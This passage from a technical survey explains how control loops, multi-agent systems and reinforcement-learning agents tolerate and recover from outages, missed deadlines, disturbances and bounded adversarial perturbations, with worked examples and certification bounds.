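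Feng and Tesi also describe a controller that makes much better use of the time between outages. It sits beside the actuator and contains a model of the system. When measurements stop, it simulates the system and keeps adjusting its commands instead of freezing the last one. If the sensor transmits every $\Delta$ seconds, the loop stays stable whenever

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\Delta}{\tau_D} < 1.$$

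With a message every 0.1 seconds and an outage beginning every 0.5 seconds on average, the second term is 0.2, so outages may take up almost 80% of the time. This budget is the best possible for limits of this kind, because once the sum reaches 1, some permitted pattern of outages blocks every message, and no controller can stabilize an unstable system without messages.

Stability here means only that bounded disturbances keep the state bounded. The bound can be too large to be useful, because a silence between two messages may last up to

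$$\frac{\kappa + \eta\Delta}{1 - 1/T - \Delta/\tau_D} + \Delta.$$

With $\kappa = \eta = 1$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and the sum at 0.9, that is 11.1 time units. Over a silence that long, an unmodeled constant disturbance of 0.001 would carry the state of the one-variable system about 66 units from its predicted value.

### Missed deadlines

A loop can also lose commands because the controller's computer is too busy to finish a calculation on time. Engineers often describe what the loop must tolerate with a weakly-hard limit, which allows at most $m$ missed deadlines in any $K$ consecutive ones. This applies the window rule for counting surprises to deadlines. Designers can also miss deadlines deliberately within this limit. *REPOSE* (2026), for instance, does this to fit security checks onto a processor that also runs control tasks.

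For a simple stability check, suppose the state is a single number that halves at each step when the controller is on time and grows by half when it misses its deadline. With one miss in every two steps, the state is multiplied by $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ every two steps, so it shrinks. With two misses in every three, it is multiplied by $0.5 \times 1.5^2 = 1.125$ every three steps, so it grows.

With several variables, each kind of step multiplies the state by a matrix, and the order of the steps matters. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, therefore build a small automaton that generates every permitted sequence of hits and misses. They then estimate the worst long-run growth per step over all of these sequences:

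$$\lim_{\ell\to\infty}\ \max_{\text{permitted sequences}} \|A_{a_\ell}\cdots A_{a_2}A_{a_1}\|^{1/\ell}.$$

This quantity is called the constrained joint spectral radius. If it is below 1, the loop is stable under every permitted sequence. It is hard to compute exactly, so software computes lower and upper bounds.

The example is a model typical of the process industry, with a standard controller that runs every 0.5 seconds. The result depends on whether the computer stops a late calculation ("kill") or lets it finish during the next period and starts no new one until then ("skip-next"). In the cases below, the actuator holds its previous command in the meantime. With skip-next, a miss is a period in which no calculation finishes.

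| Permitted misses | Growth per step, kill | Growth per step, skip-next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in any 2 | 0.926 to 1.029: undecided | 0.958: stable |
| 1 in any 3 | 0.894 to 0.971: stable | 0.917 to 0.988: stable |
| 2 in any 5 | 0.905 to 1.002: undecided | 0.937 to 1.038: undecided |
| 2 in any 6 | 0.903 to 0.974: stable | 0.917 to 0.991: stable |

The limits "1 in any 3" and "2 in any 6" allow the same share of misses, but the second also allows two in a row, so proving stability under it is the stronger result. A proof for one limit also covers every stricter limit. The undecided cases may well be stable, since every lower bound the researchers found was below 1.

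A check that needs less computation reduces the whole state to one number, which *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (Gaukler, Rheinfels et al., 2019) calls a damage counter. The counter is an upper bound on the state's size. The computer multiplies it by a factor below 1 after each hit and usually by a factor above 1 after each miss. With factors of 0.9 and 1.5, for example, ten steps with one miss multiply the counter by 0.58, while ten steps with four misses multiply it by 2.69. This method therefore could not prove the loop safe if four misses were always allowed in every ten steps. But two ten-step periods with one miss each offset one period with four, so the loop can tolerate occasional overloads if they are far enough apart. The computer can update the counter as it runs and use it to decide whether the loop can tolerate another miss.

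The drawback is that the counter, in its simplest form, pessimistically treats every missed deadline as a push in the worst possible direction. Gaukler and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that jumps straight to its target whenever the controller misses a deadline. Even then, the simple counter may rise at each miss.

*SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that checks safety instead of stability. In one test, two variables must both stay between $-6$ and 6, with at most one missed deadline in any ten. An earlier method based on a single number could prove this only for starting points within 1.95 of the centre, or about 8% of the allowed square. Yet a miss does no harm in this system, because the actuator then applies zero input and both variables shrink on their own.

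SAW proved the whole square safe in about ten seconds. It divides the safe region into cells and calculates which cells the system could reach in one step after a hit and after a miss. It keeps the cells from which no permitted sequence of $K$ steps leaves the safe region. It then removes cells that could lead to a rejected one until none are left to remove. This avoids much of the pessimism, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the tests had at most two variables. A grid that is too coarse can also make the tool reject safe starting points.

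### The largest disturbance a specification allows

Stability is often weaker or stronger than what a designer wants. A heating system may have to bring a room to a certain temperature by a deadline, and it makes little difference whether the temperature would eventually settle. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, start from a specification $\psi$ in temporal logic over a finite number of steps. For a system that starts at $x$, they define resilience as

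$$g_\psi(x) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every run from } x \text{ with disturbances up to } \varepsilon \text{ satisfies } \psi\}.$$

If the system fails even without disturbances, its resilience is zero. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* uses the same kind of measure to design controllers, but Saoud and colleagues analyse systems with no control inputs left to choose.

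For a linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + d_k$, suppose that the state must be inside a target region after exactly $N$ steps. The region has flat sides, each given by an inequality $G_i x \le H_i$. The final state is the undisturbed one plus a weighted sum of the disturbances, so we can find the worst disturbance for each side separately. The researchers use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, to replace the condition "for all disturbances" with a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. When $\varepsilon$ limits each component of the disturbance, the answer is

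$$g_\psi(x) = \min_i \frac{H_i - G_iA^N x}{\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\|G_iA^j\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a row's entries. The numerator is the room left before the undisturbed run would cross side $i$. The denominator is the furthest that disturbances of size 1 could push the state towards that side.

In one example, two variables must both lie between $-3.5$ and $2.5$ after three steps. Without disturbances, a run starting at $(-4, 6)$ ends at about $(-3.18, 0.11)$, where the first variable is 0.316 above its lower limit. Disturbances of size $\varepsilon$ can move that variable by up to $2.71\varepsilon$ over the three steps, so the resilience is $0.316/2.71 \approx 0.117$. Because the system is linear and the specification is convex, the least resilient point of a starting region is always one of its corners. If both variables start between $-4$ and $6$, the worst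 corner is $(-4, 6)$, so the system tolerates disturbances of up to about 0.117 from every starting point in that square.

The paper also applies the method to a ring of nine rooms that start at 24 to 25 °C and must be at 21 to 22 °C after three steps. It reports that the system tolerates errors of up to 2.23 °C in the outside temperature. The printed parameters don't give this result. With them, rooms that all start at 24 °C cool to 20.9 °C, below the target range, even without any disturbance. One of the parameters is probably a misprint.

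If a specification combines several requirements that must all hold, its resilience is the smallest of their separate values. If meeting any one of them is enough, the largest separate value is only a lower bound on the resilience. Saoud and colleagues illustrate this with two target boxes that share an edge. The undisturbed run lands exactly on that edge, so its resilience is zero for either box alone, but it can land up to 0.5 away in any direction and still be in one of them. The lower bound also applies to a requirement to reach a target "within $N$ steps", because the system may arrive at any of several steps.

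For nonlinear systems, linear bounds are another source of pessimism. For a car that follows another at a set distance, the researchers first replaced the equations of motion with linear bounds and obtained a resilience of 0.0042. They then searched for the smallest harmful disturbance with dReal, a solver that handles nonlinear inequalities directly, and obtained 0.0121 for the same specification, almost three times as large.

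## Measuring recovery time

Recovery time is the time a control loop takes to regain its desired condition after losing it. A proof of stability shows that the loop will return to its target, but an operator also needs to know when it will be ready for another disturbance, which depends on the recovery time. Recovery time also determines which surprises merge into one burst.

### Return without a deadline

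Dijkstra's *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973) showed how to build a network of simple machines that reaches correct operation from any starting state in a finite number of steps. His *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* describes the usual approach, which is to test beforehand any step that could take the system out of its "legitimate" states. Such tests keep a system in legitimate states, but they don't help once a fault has put it in a bad state.

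In a standard example, the machines form a ring and each holds a number from 0 to 3. The first machine may move if its number equals the last machine's, and it moves by adding one (3 becomes 0). Every other machine may move if its number differs from that of the machine before it, and it moves by copying that number. The ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine may move. Suppose a fault leaves three machines holding 0, 2 and 1, so that both the second and the third may move. If the second moves, the numbers become 0, 0 and 1, and only the third may move next. If the third moves instead, they become 0, 2 and 2, and only the second may move next. Either move repairs the ring, although no machine reads the whole ring or detects the fault.

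Self-stabilization doesn't require recovery within a set time. In a finite system, though, the number of moves before recovery can't exceed the number of illegitimate states, because a system that could revisit one of those states could repeat the cycle forever and never recover. In a large network, that limit may be enormous. Even recovery from one small change, such as a lost link, can take as long as recovery from the worst possible state. Some self-stabilizing algorithms, called superstabilizing, also recover quickly from any single change to the network.

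### A deadline that counts only undisturbed steps

An agent may fail to recover because it doesn't try or because the environment makes recovery impossible. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues) illustrates the difference with a customer service agent that must keep its inbox empty. If messages arrive too quickly, even a diligent agent may never empty the inbox. It would then fail a requirement to empty the inbox repeatedly, just as an agent that ignores its messages would.

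Recovery time here means how quickly the agent would finish if the environment didn't interfere. A controller $k$-maintains a condition if, from every state the system can reach, it restores the condition within $k$ steps whenever the environment doesn't interfere during those steps. If the environment does interfere, the count restarts.

The main example has two buffers that hold up to three objects each. The environment adds objects to the first buffer, and the agent must keep that buffer empty. In one step, the agent can either move an object from the first buffer to the second or remove an object from the second by processing it. In the worst case, both buffers are full, and the agent needs six undisturbed steps to process three objects and move the other three across.

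The agent can sometimes recover in shorter gaps, depending on what happened earlier. Suppose the first buffer is empty, the second is full, and one object arrives after every two of the agent's steps. The agent processes an old object and then moves the new one across, which empties the first buffer before the next arrival. But if two objects arrive together just once, the agent has moved only one of them by the time the next object arrives. It never catches up, even though objects now arrive no faster than before, so the extra object and all later arrivals form one endless burst. Baral and colleagues describe a run that ends in this kind of loop.

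The researchers' algorithm constructs a $k$-maintaining controller, or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of states. They also point out that self-stabilization is essentially $k$-maintainability for some finite $k$, with every state as a possible starting point. But each of Dijkstra's machines can use only its own state and its neighbours' states, whereas a $k$-maintaining controller can use the state of the whole system.

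### How long a shield may interfere

In *Shield Synthesis*, the deadline applies to the shield, the component that corrects another system's outputs: it must hand control back within $k$ steps.

One example is a traffic light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. It must never show green to both roads, and it must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches and before it switches green from one road to the other. The full controller may be too complex to verify, so engineers attach a shield that enforces only these three rules.

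Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller turns the highway's light green as well. The shield must immediately show red either to the highway or to both roads. Either could be what the controller should have chosen, and the correct choice determines which outputs are allowed next. The controller may then turn the highway green if both lights should have been red, but not if the farm road should have stayed green. The shield allows for both possibilities and counts a second violation only if the next output fits neither.

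After a violation, a $k$-stabilizing shield may change the controller's outputs for at most $k$ steps in a row, so $k$ measures how long the controller may be overridden. If a second violation occurs during that period, this limit no longer applies, and the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it stops trying to keep its changes small. The shield enforces the rules in both cases.

### Recovering and then holding

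A quick recovery is of little use if the agent immediately loses the condition again. The agent with two buffers could meet its six-step deadline by emptying the first buffer, moving an object back into it and emptying it again, forever. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore combine a recovery deadline $\alpha$ with a minimum durability $\beta$, which is how long the condition must then last. They use signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on measurements over time. For a condition $\varphi$, such as "the robot is in its lane", they define

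$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) \;=\; \neg\varphi\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\ \mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi.$$

Here $\mathbf{U}$ means "until" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". The condition may be false until some moment no later than $\alpha$, and must then stay true for at least $\beta$. Only the first recovery counts, so if the robot returns to its lane for an instant and drifts out again, it has failed, even if it returns for good before the deadline.

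To measure how well a system did, let $t_{\text{rec}}$ be the time until the condition is next true and $t_{\text{dur}}$ the time for which it then stays true. The result is the pair

$$(\alpha - t_{\text{rec}},\ \ t_{\text{dur}} - \beta).$$

The first number is the time left before the deadline, and the second is how much longer than required the condition lasted. A negative number means the system missed that bound.

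Suppose a robot leaves its lane three times in a log that covers steps 0 to 36, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$.

| Steps outside the lane | Recovery time | Durability | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 5 | (3, 1) |
| 11 to 14 | 4 | 9 | (1, 5) |
| 24 | 1 | 12 | (4, 8) |

The robot met both bounds every time. Its third recovery was the fastest and lasted longest, so it can't be the worst. (It may have lasted more than 12 steps, since the log ends there.) The second recovery was slower than the first but lasted longer, so we can't say which of them was worse without deciding how many steps of durability make up for one step of delay. Chen and colleagues leave that decision to the user and report every pair that is tied for worst, called the non-dominated pairs, which here gives the set $\{(3,1),(1,5)\}$.

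An ordinary comparison of pairs can sometimes rank a failure equal to a success. If we tighten the deadline to $\alpha = 3$, the three pairs become $(1,1)$, $(-1,5)$ and $(2,8)$. The ordinary comparison still ties the first two, although the robot missed its deadline in the second. Chen and colleagues therefore compare signs first, so a pair that meets both bounds always ranks above one that misses either. The worst set is then $\{(-1,5)\}$.

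Their method of finding the worst case has a flaw. It applies "always" to the whole formula, so it takes the worst pairs over every step of the log, not just the steps at which the robot leaves its lane. At step 10 the robot is in its lane but about to leave it, so its recovery time is 0 and its durability is 1. With $\alpha = 5$, this gives $(5,-3)$, which misses a bound and so replaces both pairs in the worst set. If $\beta$ is at least 2, any robot that leaves its lane after being in it will fail this test, however well it recovers.

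The end of a log has the same effect. In one simulation, a delivery drone stayed below its height limit throughout its 130-second flight, yet the result was $(4,-4)$ because no time remained after the final instant. It is safer to compute pairs only at the moments when the system loses the condition, as in the table.

The same drone swayed under its load and repeatedly came within 1.5 metres of a building. With both bounds set to 4 seconds, its worst recovery took 4.25 seconds, and it then stayed more than 1.5 metres away for 9.8 seconds.

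A second simulation shows that these measurements also depend on the environment. Random displacements scattered members of a flock of 30 simulated birds during three 50-second periods. In the worst case, the flock took 72.7 seconds to become one connected group again and then stayed connected for 47.2 seconds. The recovery time was counted from 130.2 seconds into the run, but the displacements continued until 150 seconds, so only 52.9 of the 72.7 seconds were undisturbed. The flock broke up again at 250.1 seconds, just after the next displacements began at 250 seconds, so the 47.2 seconds mainly reflect how soon the next disturbance came. Two agents' durability can be compared fairly only if both face the same disturbances.

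### What recovery costs an AI agent

An agent can recover quickly and still waste a great deal of effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures this effort for embodied agents, which control a body, in this case in simulated homes. The researchers first use ordinary runs to estimate how much planning, movement and time each stage of a task normally takes. If a run departs from this norm at step $t_d$ and returns to acceptable progress at step $t_r$, its recovery cost is

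$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r}\frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\,g_t.$$

Here $W$ is the normal amount of work remaining at $t_d$, and $\Delta\tau_t/\tau^*_t$ is the step's length relative to normal. The term $g_t$ combines three kinds of excess over the norm: planning and perception, movement and retries, and "state debt", which covers lost progress and added risk. Effort below the norm counts as zero, so savings in one place don't offset waste in another. Dividing by $W$ makes the same detour count twice as much when half as much work remains.

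Across ten methods tested on 400 household tasks, successful runs had an average recovery cost of 11.6 without deliberate disturbances and 36.3 with physical ones. Reflexion and CoPAL completed almost the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

Recovery cost can also mislead on its own. The method with the lowest cost, ReAct at 6.5, completed only 38.5% of its tasks. A lower cost also does not guarantee a faster recovery. When the researchers gave a planner a record of its progress to make it more consistent, its recovery cost fell from 51.0 to 43.0, but its average recovery window grew from 2.63 to 3.00. Operators need the recovery window to know how far apart disturbances must be.

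### Recovery in a group of agents

Agents that work together must agree on what has changed before they can all respond. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore time beliefs and actions separately. After a change in the environment, every agent must learn the new facts within $\alpha_1$ steps and hold the correct belief for at least $\beta_1$. Once they have all learned them, every agent must return to its best course of action within $\alpha_2$ steps and keep to it for at least $\beta_2$. This is possible only if the gap $\delta$ between changes is long enough:

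$$\delta > \max\{\alpha_1+\beta_1,\ \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\beta_2\}.$$

In the main experiments, the four bounds were 550, 600, 174 and 436 steps, so changes had to be more than 1,160 steps apart. A long enough gap doesn't guarantee recovery, because the agents must also use that time well.

The time to correct the group's beliefs has three parts: noticing the change, gathering evidence about what changed, and telling the other agents. To avoid false alarms, an agent flags a change only after several bad predictions, such as 12 in the last 30 steps. It then compares possible explanations until the evidence favors one by a large enough margin. Requiring a larger margin slows recovery but makes the new belief more likely to be right and so to last.

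Alshammari and Bennis tested this on agents that repeatedly chose among 16 options, whose average rewards changed at step 1,400 of 2,500. The agents formed a ring in which each could message only its two neighbours. The table shows three of the methods.

| Method | Recovery time, 10 agents | Recovery time, 300 agents | Messages, 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 1,100 | 1,100 | None |
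| Messages only about detected changes | 400 | 950 | 54,000 |
| Constant sharing of results, plus messages about changes | 160 | 150 | 1,581,000 |

In the second method, information about a change has to travel around the ring, so recovery slows as the ring grows. A variant in which agents act on their own evidence without waiting for the rest of the ring recovered in only 410 steps with 300 agents and sent no more messages than the original method. The agents that didn't communicate probably never recovered. Their reported recovery time of 1,100 steps equals the number of steps that remained after the change, and their average reward stayed at 0.95, while the agents that shared constantly reached about 1.2.

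### Damage that outlasts the recovery

An agent may get its task back on course but leave damage behind. For example, a household robot that drops a glass may deliver everything else on time while the broken glass is still on the floor. State debt captures some of this harm, but the recovery cost includes that debt only up to $t_r$, when the task is back on course.

An agent that has just recovered may be less ready for the next burst, even without visible damage. In the two-buffer example, the agent succeeds whenever the first buffer is empty, even if the second is full. If three objects arrive together while the second buffer is full, the agent needs six steps to clear them from the first, instead of the three it would need if the second were empty.

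A tester can fix this by including everything that matters in the recovery condition. If the agent must empty both buffers, its worst-case recovery takes nine undisturbed steps instead of six, but it is then fully ready for the next burst. The household robot's condition could require a clear floor as well as a task on schedule. Some damage is permanent, which makes the recovery time infinite. Averaging only the runs that recovered would leave out these cases, so a tester should report their number separately.

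### When nobody saw the condition fail

A recovery time needs a starting point. An experimenter who causes a fault knows when it happened, but an operator may learn of a fault only from its consequences. If the operator measures from detection, an agent that takes an hour to notice a fault and a minute to fix it appears to recover in a minute.

Alshammari and Bennis measure recovery time from the change itself, so it includes the delay before detection. They bound that delay by assuming that at least one agent notices the change within a fixed number of steps. They argue that if a change affects neither what the agents observe nor how well they perform, there is nothing meaningful to recover from. This argument is reasonable in their simulation, where the agents observe the rewards they are trying to maximise. It is less convincing for a language-model agent that issues refunds from a corrupted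 price list, because the agent may see nothing wrong while customers receive the wrong amounts.

Regular external checks can at least put limits on the recovery time. Suppose an auditor compares the refunds with the correct prices every ten minutes. The check at 9:00 passes, those at 9:10 and 9:20 fail, and the one at 9:30 passes. If there was only one outage, it began between 9:00 and 9:10 and ended between 9:20 and 9:30, so it lasted between 10 and 30 minutes. An operator deciding whether two faults belong to the same burst should use the longer figure. The auditor could miss an outage shorter than ten minutes.

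## Bounding the tolerance of a learned controller from below and above

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. The result is often a neural network with so many parameters that nobody can tell by reading them what the agent will do after a surprise. Researchers can seldom compute such an agent's tolerance exactly, but they can sometimes prove a lower bound on it, and they can search for failures that establish an upper bound.

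The standard model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

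$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

An agent can therefore earn a high return and still break its guarantee, as when a robot makes many deliveries and then hits the obstacle late in the run. To test for this, a tester can score each run 1 if the agent met the guarantee and 0 if it didn't, without discounting. The expected score is then the probability that the agent meets its guarantee.

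### Planning for a limited number of surprises

The probabilities in such a model usually come from limited data, so some of them will be wrong. A policy that assumes the worst about every state at once gives up a lot of reward to guard against a case that rarely happens. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) instead assumes that the environment deviates from its expected behaviour at most $D$ times, each time within limits that the designer sets.

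Their model has a fixed version and an adaptive version. In the fixed version, up to $D$ states deviate for the whole run, and the agent never learns which ones. In the adaptive version, an opponent causes deviations at up to $D$ steps, choosing them as the run unfolds, and the agent observes each one just after it happens. If a spill stays on one cell of a warehouse floor and the robot crosses it ten times, that is one surprise in the fixed version and ten in the adaptive version.

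The adaptive version is the easier one to solve. The planner adds the number of surprises the opponent has left, $d$, to the state and works backwards from the last step. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the most reward the agent can be sure of, on average, from step $t$ onwards. Then

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\min\Big\{r^0+\sum_{s'}p^0(s')\,v_{t+1}(s',d),\ \min_{(p,r)\in U_s}\Big[r+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_{t+1}(s',d-1)\Big]\Big\}.$$

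Here $r^0$ and $p^0$ are the expected reward and probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. The opponent can leave them unchanged, or use one surprise to replace them with the worst pair in the permitted set $U_s$. When $d=0$, only the undisturbed expression remains.

Suppose a robot has three deliveries to make. The short route earns 10, or nothing if there is a spill on it, and the long route always earns 6. The robot discovers a spill only after choosing its route. The calculation gives these values:

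| Deliveries left | No surprises left | One surprise left | Two surprises left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 18 |

With three deliveries and one possible spill, the robot should try the short route first. If it meets the spill, it earns nothing on that delivery, but the short route will be clear for the other two, which earn 20 in total. If it doesn't, it earns 10 and can guarantee at least another 12. Taking the long route for all three deliveries would guarantee only 18.

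The table also shows how many spills the robot can tolerate. If it is guaranteed to earn at least 20, it can tolerate one spill. If the guarantee is only 18, it can tolerate any number, because it can always take the long route.

The fixed version is NP-hard, even for very simple sets of permitted deviations, so no fast general algorithm for it is known. If transition probabilities can deviate, even computing the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard. So even a tester with a perfect model and a finished agent may be unable to compute how badly $D$ altered states could affect it.

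If only the rewards can deviate, Mannor and colleagues can find the best policy in polynomial time, but that policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose that two actions normally earn 1 each and that one of these rewards may fall to 0, but the agent doesn't know which. An agent that tosses a coin to choose earns 0.5 on average whichever reward falls, while an agent that always picks the same action may earn nothing.

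Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, explain why designers often don't want a randomised policy. A hospital would struggle to justify choosing treatments at random, and pedestrians would find a randomised car hard to predict. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the task has only two stages and a single reward can deviate. For this small case, a fast algorithm can guarantee almost a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. If transition probabilities can deviate and the budget is two, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any deterministic policy has a worst-case reward above zero.

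| Version | What can deviate | Kind of policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Rewards and transitions | Any | Polynomial time |
| Fixed | Rewards only | Randomised | Polynomial time |
| Fixed | Rewards only | Deterministic | NP-hard, even with one deviation |
| Fixed | Transitions | Either | NP-hard |

The designer still has to choose $D$. If deviations happen independently and $m$ of them are expected during the run, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their number will not exceed

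$$m+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

For a run of 100 days with a 2% chance of a surprise each day, $m=2$. With $\delta = 0.01$ the formula gives 8.1, so a budget of eight surprises is enough with 99% confidence. An exact calculation gives six, so the formula is a little cautious.

Planning with a budget that large may not earn the most on average. Mannor and colleagues simulated a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop has room for 20 items and expects ten customers a day, but occasionally a rush brings 20 at once. Planning for roughly the expected number of rushes earned about as much as planning with their true probability. Planning for no rushes, or for a rush every day, earned less.

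### Why a neural network is harder

Backward induction requires a list of states and the transition probabilities between them. A network that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixel values at every step, so there are too many possible states to list. Often nobody knows the transition probabilities either, and the tester has only a simulator that produces one run at a time.

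Exact proofs are possible for some learned controllers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses formal verification to check whether controllers that compile into digital circuits are safe. But such methods usually scale poorly with the size of the system, as *D4+* (2025), a paper on dangerous driving manoeuvres, points out. For larger networks, researchers have to use bounds instead.

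### A lower bound from added noise

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented the first certificates for the total reward of a reinforcement-learning agent. It assumes an attacker who alters what the agent observes at each step, for example by slightly changing the pixels it sees in a video game. The attack doesn't change the game itself, but it may lead the agent to choose worse actions.

The method, called randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in the agent's observation at every step, before the network receives it. If an attacker's change is small compared with this noise, the altered input looks much like one the agent might have received anyway. An agent that performs well with the noise therefore can't do much worse under the attack.

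To make this precise, let $B$ be the attacker's total budget, so that the squared sizes of all the perturbations in a run add up to at most $B^2$. An attack shifts the centre of the noise by a distance of at most $B$. Suppose that without an attack, the noisy agent earns less than some amount with probability $p'$. For Gaussian noise, a shift of $B$ can raise this probability to at most

$$p=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p')+B/\sigma\big),$$

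where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Solving for $p'$ gives the certificate. Under any attack within the budget, the $p$-th percentile of the reward is at least as high as the percentile

$$p'=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

of the same noisy agent without an attack.

For example, take $B=\sigma=0.5$ and consider the median, for which $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$. Then $p'=\Phi(-1)\approx 0.159$, so an attack can lower the median at worst to about the 16th percentile of the rewards without an attack. Suppose a tester runs the noisy agent 1,000 times without an attack and the 159th lowest reward is 300. Under any attack within the budget, at least about half of the runs will earn 300 or more. Because this percentile is estimated from a sample, a proper certificate also includes a margin for sampling error.

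The same formula applies to a guarantee that the agent either keeps or breaks. If the noisy agent avoids a collision in 98% of runs without an attack, it avoids one in at least 85% of runs under an attack with $B=\sigma$.

More noise strengthens the bound but makes the agent's task harder. For a budget of 0.5, the median falls at worst to the 31st percentile if $\sigma=1$, and to the second if $\sigma=0.25$. But if the agent can barely play with $\sigma=1$, its 31st percentile may be too low to be useful.

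### Converting size to number

The budget $B$ limits the total size of the perturbations, whereas a tolerance number is a count. To convert one to the other, suppose that every perturbation has size $\varepsilon$. Then $k$ of them use

$$\sqrt{k\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$$

of the budget, so a budget of $B$ allows $k=(B/\varepsilon)^2$. With $B=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the certificate covers 25 perturbations. Halving their size to 0.05 raises the number to 100, while a single perturbation of size 0.5 uses the whole budget.

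The attacker may place the 25 perturbations anywhere in the run, including all in a row. The guarantee weakens gradually, so the agent won't necessarily fail at the 26th. With 26 perturbations, the median falls at worst to the 15.4th percentile instead of the 15.9th. To get a tolerance number, the tester must decide how low the median may fall.

The number of perturbations allowed also depends on how the budget adds up their sizes. If it limits the sum of the sizes instead of the sum of their squares, a budget of 0.5 allows only five perturbations of size 0.1.

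A permanent fault uses up the budget quickly. If a badly calibrated sensor shifts every observation by 0.1, the certificate covers a run of only 25 steps. To cover 2,500 steps, each shift could be no larger than 0.01.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) can certify a count directly. The attacker may change a limited number of the agent's actions, so this count is close to a count of overridden actions. The deliberate noise is now in the actions, so at each step the agent has a fixed probability of taking an action it doesn't prefer.

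A cruder calculation than theirs shows why this works. Suppose the agent has two actions and takes the less preferred one 10% of the time. Whichever action the attacker forces, the agent had at least a 10% chance of taking it anyway. Forcing $k$ actions therefore makes any bad outcome at most $10^k$ times as likely. If 0.1% of runs fail without an attack, at most 1% fail with one forced action and at most 10% with two. With three, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. Mu and colleagues use a finer measure of how much an attack changes the distribution of runs. In their tests on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, more randomness in the actions made the agent more robust to attacks.

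An observation budget doesn't cover changes to the environment's dynamics. If a robot's camera misreads its position by a few centimetres, the certificate may apply. But if the floor becomes slippery, the same action leads somewhere else even when the camera is perfectly accurate, so the agent could fail at once without using any of the budget.

### What the noise costs

A certificate obtained by smoothing applies only to the agent with noise added to its input, which may perform much worse than the original. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) measured this drop in performance on three Atari games. They tested a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, and RadialDQN, a version trained to withstand attacks. They also built S-DQN, which passes the noisy image through a second network trained to remove the noise. The table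 gives average rewards, scaled so that the standard agent scores 1 without an attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05.

| Agent | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Standard DQN with noise added after training | 0.424 | 0.000 |
| S-DQN built on the standard DQN | 0.989 | 0.377 |
| RadialDQN | 0.926 | 0.210 |
| RadialDQN with noise added after training | 0.310 | 0.240 |
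| S-DQN built on RadialDQN | 0.929 | 0.735 |

Adding noise to an already trained agent cut its reward by more than half and hardly helped it under attack. Training the agent to handle the noise avoided most of this loss and raised the certified lower bounds well above those of earlier smoothed agents.

Some certificates also depend on quantities that the tester has to estimate. Besides total rewards, *CROP* certifies single decisions by calculating how far an attacker would have to shift an observation before the noisy agent chose a different action. The calculation depends on the range of values that the network can output, which *CROP* estimates from a sample of states. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the certified distance is 0.086 if the values lie between $-3.5$ and 3.5, but only 0.007 if they lie between $-10$ and 10. If the sample misses the extreme values, the certified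 distance will be too large. S-DQN avoids this problem by counting how often each action comes out best under the noise, because that frequency always lies between 0 and 1.

### Certificates for cautious agents

Two agents with the same average reward can differ greatly in how often they do badly. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a measure that penalises variation. For a total reward $X$ and a negative number $\beta$, it is

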